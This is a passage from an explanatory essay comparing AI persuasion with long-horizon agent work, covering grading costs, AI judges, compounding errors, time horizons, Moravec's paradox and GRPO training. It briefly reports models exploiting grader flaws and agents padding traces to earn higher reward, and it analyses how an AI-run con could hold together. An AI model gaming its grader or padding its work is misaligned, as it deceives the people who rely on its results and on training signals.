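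Suppose a developer spends Barnes's $100 million on tasks that cost $1,000 each. That buys 100,000 tasks. If the model attempts each one 1,000 times, the developer gets 100 million graded attempts, more than three times the number of conversations the same money would buy. Each attempt then costs $1 to grade, compared with $3.33 for ten minutes of a listener's time. The cost per attempt falls below $3.33 after about 300 attempts at each task.

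Running the attempts takes computing power, which an estimate on Redwood Research's blog puts at $0.10 to $1 for each long attempt at a hard programming task, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. One reader replied that the total, $10 to $1,000 per task, was 10 to 100 times too low. Either way, grading is no longer the obstacle, and developers have been willing to pay. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, ten times the budget in Barnes's example.

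Cheap human grading therefore favored persuasion in the years when RLHF dominated post-training. Once developers began training on tasks that a program can check, feedback became cheaper for agents' work than for persuasion, at least on those tasks.

Automatic checks could not have helped much earlier, because they teach a model only if it sometimes succeeds. When every attempt at a task fails, R equals b each time, and the policy-gradient formula gives zero. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success in 64 attempts is

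1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. An early model that almost never finished long tasks would have learned very little from them, however easy they were to check. Ratings on a 0 to 100 scale seldom cause this problem, because even a weak persuader does better in some conversations than in others.

A check can also reward the wrong thing. The interviewees' most consistent concern was models that exploit flaws in the grader, and one founder said that preventing this takes "many many iterations". Random variation is another source of error. When METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement vanished when METR reran the agents' final programs. This problem is fairly quick to check, since each training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that the value of a new pretraining method may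 not be clear until a laboratory has spent millions of dollars on computing power.

### AI graders

When neither a program nor an affordable expert can grade the work, developers often use another language model as the judge, which costs very little. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the traces from all 305 tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* for about $250, or 82 cents per task, while the human labels took more than 5,000 hours. The table shows how well the model's labels matched the human ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and how well people did on the same measure.

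| Question about each step | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge could detect when a subgoal was complete, but it was much worse at detecting progress, which training needs in order to credit individual steps. It was also too optimistic, marking subgoals as impossible about 5% of the time, compared with about 15% for people.

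AI judges agree most closely with people when someone has already divided the work into small, specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a person on 96% of 941 such decisions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a judge scored single turns from agents' work against written criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with experts was 0.85, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.87. Somebody still has to write good criteria for each kind of task, which is part of the work of building an environment.

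Judging a whole piece of work is harder. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, though the experts agreed with each other on only 71%. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found a much larger gap on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service requests. The AI judge's verdicts matched each other 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. A judge can evidently be very consistent without being right. Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark, since the paper also describes a review of 1,302 web-agent traces in which rule-based scoring undercounted successes.

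AI judges are especially likely to miss mistakes made along the way. The same paper cites Mohammadi (2026), in which judges caught only 45% of the defects in traces that ended with a correct answer. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer longer traces even when the extra steps don't help, and may overlook calls to tools that don't exist. These weaknesses matter more in training than in testing, because an agent that pads its work would earn a higher reward and learn to pad more.

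### Can a model play the listener?

If a language model could stand in for the listener, grading persuasion would be automatic and inexpensive. Moore and colleagues tested this by replacing human listeners with language models told to respond as a person would. They then compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader, a short script that only repeated that the claim was true or false.

The script changed the simulated listeners' ratings by 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did, on a 100-point scale. In one case, agreement that governments should be allowed to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92% after a conversation with the script, but hardly changed after one with GPT-5. The script ranked second when compared with five leading models, and first when the simulated listeners also had a description of how the relevant beliefs fit together. A persuader trained on these listeners might learn to favor repetition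 over argument.

Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps a small network of related beliefs, each with a probability, for each claim under discussion. Software splits the persuader's message into separate points, adjusts the probabilities each point bears on, and has a language model write a reply that fits the new beliefs. The script came last against this listener. An AI judge rated the listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, compared with 80 for those of real people and 65 for those of the ordinary simulated listener.

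This is promising, but it depends on the opinion of another AI judge. In a more direct test, which used one claim and 76 people, the researchers gave each simulated listener a real person's starting beliefs and compared where it ended up with where the person did. The new listener's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the ordinary one's 0.145. The researchers also built networks for only 27 claims, and did not train a persuader against the new listener to see whether it would persuade people better.

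The reward model in the *Science* study made models more persuasive, which shows that a stand-in for human listeners can work if it learns from real ones. Once trained, it could score more replies for almost nothing, as a set of tests does for code. But a test runs the program it grades, while a reward model only predicts how a person would react. Its predictions will probably become less reliable as the model being trained starts writing replies unlike those in the original conversations, and the developer would then have to pay more people to listen.

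## Why do small errors spoil a long task but not a persuasive message?

Better feedback can make each step of an agent's work more reliable. But a long task may require the agent to get every one of many steps right, whereas a persuader can usually succeed despite a few bad arguments.

### Multiplying small risks

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is

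p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent with 99% accuracy on each step would do very well on a test of single steps but fail most 100-step tasks. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would add less than one point to its test score but let it do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of the tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

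### An agent's half-life

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided counting steps by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If the half-life is h, the agent's chance of finishing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

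so h is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time will get through both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time.

On this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The ratios METR measured are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The original figures for GPT-5 were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes 80% horizons as four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in general. Some of the discrepancy may come from the curve METR fits, since other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizons of recent models. Doubling GPT-5's would raise its ratio to 0.36.

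In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve,

e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k controls how the failure rate changes during a task. The half-life model is the case where k equals 1, and a lower k means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for METR's human testers. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, a little below METR's range.

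The two models' estimates differ much more at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, and the newer curve gives about 37 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Bad luck or the wrong task?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, even if those rates imply a falling failure rate, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other, harder half.

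| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The failure rate never changes within any of these tasks. But the average success rate falls more slowly than it would if all the tasks shared one constant failure rate, in which case it would fall from 38% to about 15% (38% squared), not 25%. The agent seems to become more reliable because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Zhao proves that when the slope b of METR's curve is below 1, as it is whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

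The same caution applies to comparisons with people. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

Repeated attempts at one task are more informative. If failures were mostly random slips, an agent would often fail a task once and complete it the next time. As Zhao notes, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Many failures therefore come from tasks that a particular agent can't do, and pⁿ describes those poorly. Nor can each minute a task takes a person be counted as an equal step, because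 tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simple formula also assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next step harder. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when it does. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. After a mistake, the program may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

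At worst, the first mistake makes every later step wrong as well. Suppose a task has T steps and the program makes its first mistake at any given step with a probability of at most ε. A mistake at the first step then costs T wrong steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.2 wrong steps in a 20-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. A program that always got back on track after a mistake would average only 0.2 wrong steps even in the longer task.

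This is an upper limit, and imitation often works better. But it suggests why it could matter so much that published bug fixes leave out false starts. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the program over several rounds of interaction, so that it also learns from situations its own decisions led to.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, using a task that requires no planning. Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it received a word and had to add the matching number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, an open one with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

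Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that were all correct or contained a chosen share of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was all correct, but they did worse as the share of mistakes rose. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer.

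Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may push models toward correct answers instead of likely text. Or the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context. Deleting old turns also helped the ordinary models, so reinforcement learning isn't the only remedy.

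Reasoning models can still be less likely to get a step right when it belongs to a longer task, so p itself can depend on the task's length. Zhao gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. When the chain ended after 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the chain continued to 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in only 573. Three more experiments with this model and one from OpenAI had similar results. Most of the decline seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from having to give more answers.

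*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failures accelerate as tasks get longer. In one test, performance collapsed within as few as 16 steps. The paper's figures are hard to interpret, though, because it projects 24% success on 100-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero.

### Catching mistakes

So far every mistake has been final. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is

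p + (1 − p) × r

With p at 99% and r at 90%, the effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and the task length with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but at this error rate a 100-step task would become only about 10% longer even if each repair took ten steps.

Noticing the mistake is the harder part. A programming agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but if it misreads an instruction, its program may still pass every test it writes. In 2025, METR compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for important information themselves.

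As agents get better at fixing the mistakes they can see, a larger share of their remaining failures will come from mistakes they can't see. This may be one reason METR saw Claude Mythos 5 misread instructions and prioritize poorly on some of METR's hardest tasks.

An agent can sometimes catch mistakes without a test by answering the same question several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate falls to zero as the number of disks increases.

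The researchers asked a model for one move at a time and gave it only the information that move required. They discarded answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes would leave about one mistake in the whole solution. A lead of four votes would reduce the expected number to 0.01, giving the model a 99% chance of solving the entire puzzle without a mistake. This takes only slightly more than four answers per move. The real system completed all the moves without an error, using a fairly small model with no special training in reasoning.

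Voting works because the mistakes are scattered. If a model misreads an instruction the same way most of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. It also helps to vote early. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on answers that combined many steps, the improvement was marginal, perhaps because many of those answers already contained a mistake.

The puzzle experiment is strong evidence that unreliable steps can produce a reliable result, but much weaker evidence about autonomous competence, because the researchers had already decided what the steps were and how to choose each move. An agent with a month-long project has to work out both for itself, and two sensible plans may have no steps in common to vote on.

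### Are text predictors doomed?

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it. LeCun argued that each token carries some risk of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Sinha and colleagues note that this assumes the risk is constant and independent at each step, and that the model never corrects itself.

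If these assumptions hold, the chance of completing the task is again pⁿ, so the conclusion follows. Early agents came fairly close to meeting the second assumption, because they often repeated actions that had failed. The first assumption was, if anything, too generous to them, because earlier mistakes affect later answers.

But models could still succeed at long tasks if their error rate keeps falling. To succeed half the time at a task of n steps, an agent needs an error rate per step, after repairs, of at most about 0.69/n. A task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower, which the argument doesn't rule out.

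Error rates have fallen a long way. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers reasoning models could look up and add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If every addition was equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Software tasks are less uniform, but under the half-life model, the failure rate per minute of human work fell roughly 600-fold as the time horizon grew from about four minutes to a working week.

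LeCun's broader conclusion doesn't hold, because today's agents still write one token at a time and can write a token that begins a correction. A defender of LeCun could reply that these agents are no longer pure text predictors, since they use tools and have learned from the results of their own attempts. That is a fair point, but only about pretraining, which gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

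### One good argument may be enough

Consider an agent with ten steps to complete, each with a 90% chance of success. It finishes the task 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Now consider a persuader who makes ten claims, each with only a 10% chance of changing the listener's mind. If the claims are independent and an unconvincing one does no harm, at least one will work

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

of the time. The persuader does better even though each claim is nine times less likely to succeed than each of the agent's steps. The agent needs every step to work, while the persuader needs only one claim to work. This fits the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that persuading someone is largely a matter of finding the right piece of counterevidence.

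Claims that each move the listener a little are similarly forgiving. Suppose that a tenth of the roughly 37 claims in a typical AI conversation had no effect. If persuasion follows the logarithm of the number of useful claims, as it did across the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the loss is

4.2 × ln(1/0.9) / ln(37/12) ≈ 0.4 points

out of about 13. An agent that failed a tenth of its steps would get through a 37-step task only 2% of the time.

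False claims could do more damage than useless ones, but listeners in those experiments mostly didn't notice them. If noticing one false claim ended the listener's trust, a single false claim could ruin a persuasive message, just as a single error can ruin a long task. With ten false claims and a 1% chance of noticing each, the listener would still trust the persuader at the end of 90% of conversations. With a 10% chance, that would fall to 35%. Models might therefore be much less persuasive with a listener who checks facts or knows the subject well.

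Some of an agent's work can tolerate mistakes. If an agent summarizes 50 articles and gets one wrong, the other 49 summaries are still useful. Time horizons leave out work that splits so easily into separate parts, so they measure agents on the kind of work in which one mistake is most likely to affect the rest.

### Persuasion with no room for error

If mistakes matter more in tasks whose steps depend on each other, persuasion should become fragile when it has the same structure.

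A long negotiation combines persuasion with steps that can't be undone. Suppose an AI system is selling a house. Each good argument about the garden or the local schools helps, and the buyer can ignore a weak one. But if the system reveals the lowest price the owner would accept, it can't take that back. With a 1% chance of this in each message, it would have a 67% chance of getting through 40 messages without revealing the price. It can correct many other mistakes, such as a wrong floor area, before anyone signs a contract.

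A con that lasts for weeks is more like a long software task, because every new lie has to fit all the earlier ones. Among n statements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Suppose the victim has a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing a contradiction in any given pair, and noticing one ends the con.

| Statements | Pairs | Chance that the con survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 61% |
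| 200 | 19,900 | 14% |

A swindler can explain away some contradictions, and trusting victims may overlook others. A model can also try the same story on thousands of people and continue only with those who believe it, so the con may succeed even if most attempts fail. But deceiving one particular person for weeks requires the same kind of consistency as a long task, and the experiments with 15-minute conversations give little reason to think models are good at that.

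By contrast, an action that can't be undone can do serious harm without any compounding. An agent can delete a company's only copy of its customer records in one step, and a 99% success rate is little reassurance if the one failure in 100 attempts is that deletion.

The number of actions an agent can't reverse may therefore matter more than the total number. In the 98-action run that included a message to the wrong person, only two actions had outside effects. Asking the user to confirm those two would have taken a few seconds and could have prevented the mistake.

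## Does Moravec's paradox explain the difference?

The explanations so far concern how developers train models and how tasks are built. Moravec's paradox points to a much older cause, which is how natural selection shaped the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

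### Why seeing is harder than arithmetic

Moravec argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, it feels difficult because people are still bad at it, and it may be quite simple for a machine.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much work goes into seeing. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

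1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly used computers that ran about a million instructions per second. These were a thousand times too slow to match the retina, but they could easily beat people at arithmetic. Moravec (2000) writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that a person calculating in longhand uses tens of billions of neurons to produce about one digit per second.

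Programmers in those years also wrote most of a machine's rules by hand. They could do this for checkers, but nobody can write down how they recognize a face.

### The argument applied to language models

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, both formerly of Epoch AI, applied the paradox to current models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that AI progresses fastest on skills that emerged recently in evolution, such as advanced language and chess. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* similarly uses the paradox to explain why agency and common sense lag behind reasoning. Extended to persuasion, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

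1. The longer and more strongly natural selection has refined a human skill, the harder it is to build into a machine.
2. Changing people's minds with words is a recent skill.
3. Pursuing goals in a changing world is an ancient one.
4. Models should therefore become good at persuasion before they become good at acting.

The first premise includes the strength of selection, a refinement from Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thinks it was under little selection pressure before humans, since an animal gains little from communicating well with others that communicate badly.

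Erdil also considers which parts of human ability natural selection could have refined. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain could hold about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain most of what an adult knows, but it can specify the brain's general design and how it learns. People's advantage at ancient skills would then come largely from better learning methods, and a machine with worse methods might still catch up if it had far more data.

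### Is persuasion a recent skill?

Influencing others is older than language, which is fairly recent. Mercier and Sperber (2011) note in *Why do humans reason?* that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, and that dishonest senders threaten it by manipulating receivers. Animals face this problem too. A deer's large antlers reliably signal strength because a weak deer couldn't spare the resources to grow them.

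Most human statements come with no such guarantee. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which includes judging how far to trust a speaker and checking new claims against what they already believe. If a listener doesn't trust a speaker enough to accept a claim, the speaker can still argue for it. Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments and evaluate other people's.

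Their evidence includes the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone, but about 80% did after discussing it in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

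Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that evolutionary explanations can be "just so" stories, and good performance in groups doesn't prove what reasoning evolved for. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that they may be right about the origin of reasoning but argues that people then came to use it for reflection and decisions. Even on Evans's view, selection could have acted on persuasion for as long as people have reasoned.

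In that case, the second premise is doubtful, and the paradox may predict that persuasion is hard for machines. Barnes's evolutionary reason for doubt in *Risks from AI persuasion* supports the same conclusion.

Moravec's own ranking also implies that persuasion would come late. The 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and "social interaction" is among the highest peaks, beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Two years later, Moravec expected robots that could do almost any simple chore by about 2010. He expected robots that could model people's beliefs and feelings to come two robot generations later and need 1,000 times as much computing power. Instead, chatbots out-argued champion debaters before general-purpose chore robots came into ordinary use.

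Erdil suggests a rough test of how much selection a skill has undergone. Strong selection should leave people with similar ability, so if typical and outstanding people differ greatly after equal training, that suggests AI will master the skill early. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters were only 1.8 times as persuasive as random laypeople, despite far more training. By contrast, Erdil thinks the best mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons alone. By this test, persuasion looks like an old, well-refined skill that AI should have mastered late. The test is crude, though, because someone twice as skilled may not shift people's views twice as far.

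Epistemic vigilance fits the experiments more easily. It should protect people more from unsupported claims than from good evidence, and models did persuade people mainly with facts and arguments. Listeners rarely noticed false claims, perhaps because people can check a claim against their beliefs only if they know something about the subject. Natural selection may have made people wary of pressure from rivals without making them good at checking statistics from strangers.

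### Is pursuing a goal an ancient one?

Patel objected to the third premise during the interview. He argued that making long-term plans and carrying them out is what separates humans from other animals, so this ability is also recent, and AI should master it soon. A lion can stalk a gazelle, but evolution has prepared it for that hunt. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that the genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for pursuing them. In his view, humans surpassed other animals largely because language and culture let them learn from each other.

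They may have had different abilities in mind. Adjusting to prey that changes direction is a much older ability than coordinating a six-week project. An agent needs both, and Erdil gave an example of a model that seemed to lack the older one. Claude could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch between what models say and what they do the "knowing-doing gap".

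However, the premise doesn't fit the evidence on time horizons well, because most of METR's tasks involve software. Programming is less than a century old, and Erdil's 2024 essay lists software engineering among the jobs that AI should automate early. So the paradox doesn't clearly explain why programming agents lagged behind persuasive chatbots. Even programming may require older abilities, such as noticing that something has gone wrong. If agents lagged because they lacked those abilities, the abilities can't have been very hard to build, because the longest time horizon grew about twentyfold between April 2025 and November 2026.

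In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) predicted more specifically that AI would become slower and more expensive as it took on agentic work. Computers were perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. The last figure is in line with METR's measurements. But it describes speed on work that AI finishes, and agents could be fairly slow and still learn to complete much longer tasks.

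Besiroglu told Patel that success in specific software environments wouldn't be enough to show general agency. Finishing an unfamiliar video game would be better evidence, provided that the game was too new to have tutorials online. That condition implies that a model may do well at an ancient skill when people have written down how to do it.

### A biased sample of tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the paradox exists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either group, because the easy tasks are boring and the hard ones offer little hope of progress. They concentrate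 on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes it seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

This selection can create a strong pattern from nothing. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each combination of easy and hard, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five from each of the other groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is

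(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) ≈ −0.67

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* likewise argues that difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines are poorly aligned, not opposite. Erdil instead thinks the two would be related if natural selection hadn't made some difficult skills feel easy.

Narayanan's objection applies especially well here, because people chose to compare persuasion with long tasks after noticing that models were better at persuasion. The popular version of the paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, also doesn't fit this pair well. Long software tasks take professionals hours or days, while almost anyone can attempt to change a friend's mind, so if the popular version were right, models should have become good at long software tasks first.

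### Well recorded and cheaply graded

A rival rule, which doesn't involve evolution, is that a learning system can easily learn a skill when people have recorded it well and developers can grade it with little effort. Narayanan similarly suggests that the available knowledge and the lack of quick, accurate feedback may be what limit AI reasoning. The table compares the two rules.

| Skill | Moravec's paradox | Records and grading | What happened by late 2026 |
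|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | Early | AI proved theorems that had been open for decades |
| Tidy software tasks | Early | Early, once developers train on automatic checks | About a working week at 50% success |
| Designing AI evaluations | Early | Late | METR found none of the AI designs useful |
| Using a computer by sight | Late | Late, until developers collect action traces | Improved, after starting far behind software |
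| Driving | Late | Late, until there is enough driving data | Driverless taxis in several cities |
| Household chores | Late | Late | General-purpose robots not in ordinary use |
| Persuasion in text | Unclear | Early | Ahead of elite debaters |

The rules agree on most rows, so most rows don't help us choose between them. Designing evaluations is more informative. It is a new skill that natural selection hasn't directly shaped, so Moravec's paradox suggests models should be good at it, but they are still weak. Erdil's essay does warn that research lacks abundant, high-quality data. But if that explains the delay, the cause is a shortage of records rather than the skill's evolutionary age.

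Computer vision is another problem for the evolutionary order. Sight is much older than speech, yet AI became good at recognizing objects in photographs around 2012, years before chatbots wrote fluent English. Narayanan notes that researchers had developed most of the underlying ideas before Moravec's book came out. They still needed faster chips and large collections of labeled photographs. This shows that enough data and computing power can reverse the expected order. It doesn't refute the paradox, because recognizing objects is only part of human vision, and later models still had trouble reading a computer screen.

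The rival rule doesn't cover arithmetic or early chess programs, which followed rules that people had written. It also seems to predict that coding agents should have been good from the start, since the web is full of code and tests are easy to run. Its defenders reply that the web has few records of how programmers work, and that early models succeeded too rarely to learn from the tests. Evidence supports both points, but people added them after seeing the results. A fairer test would rank new tasks by how much recorded practice exists and how much effort grading takes, then predict the order in which models will master them.

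Evolution may still explain why people need so little training. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes a child's learning as far more sophisticated than AI training methods, though developers can partly make up for this with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Where data are scarce, as in household chores, people keep their advantage. There is a huge written record of persuasion, so how long ago it evolved may have mattered little.

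Moravec's paradox therefore describes some of the unevenness in what AI can do, but it doesn't explain why models became persuasive before they became reliable agents. Its prediction for persuasion depends on whether the skill evolved recently. If persuasion is ancient, as some arguments suggest, the paradox wrongly predicts that it would be hard for AI.

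## Is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks closing the gap?

If agents lagged because early training never rewarded finished work, they should have started to catch up once developers rewarded it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards finished work, and leading developers have used it on a large scale since late 2024. Time horizons grew faster over roughly the same period, but other things changed too.

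### Eight attempts at one task

The best-known version of the method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It scores a model's attempts at a task by comparing them with each other:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program marks each attempt, usually with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Each attempt gets a score, equal to its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks.
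4. Training changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to do what it did in attempts with positive scores, and less likely to do what it did in the others.

Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the scores are

pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

fail: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The division gives rare results more weight. A single pass among eight attempts would score +2.65, while four passes would score +1 each.

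If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average, so every score is zero and the weights don't change, even if one attempt was a single line of code away from passing. The same happens when all eight pass. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a fail |
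|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

This can let a model progress to longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour, meaning that its chance of success halves with each extra hour the task would take a human. It passes about one in eight attempts at a three-hour task, so a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of containing at least one pass. On a ten-hour task, that chance is under 1%. But if training on the shorter tasks raises the half-life to three hours, the chance on ten-hour tasks rises to 57%, and those tasks become useful for training too. Real success rates don't follow the half-life model closely, but any agent whose success rate falls with task length will show a similar pattern.

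### From math problems to long traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. One version of the model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without seeing any example answers. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple programs checked its math answers and ran its code against tests. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Because DeepSeek started with a finished base model and changed only this stage of training, the experiment is good evidence that the method itself improves mathematical ability.

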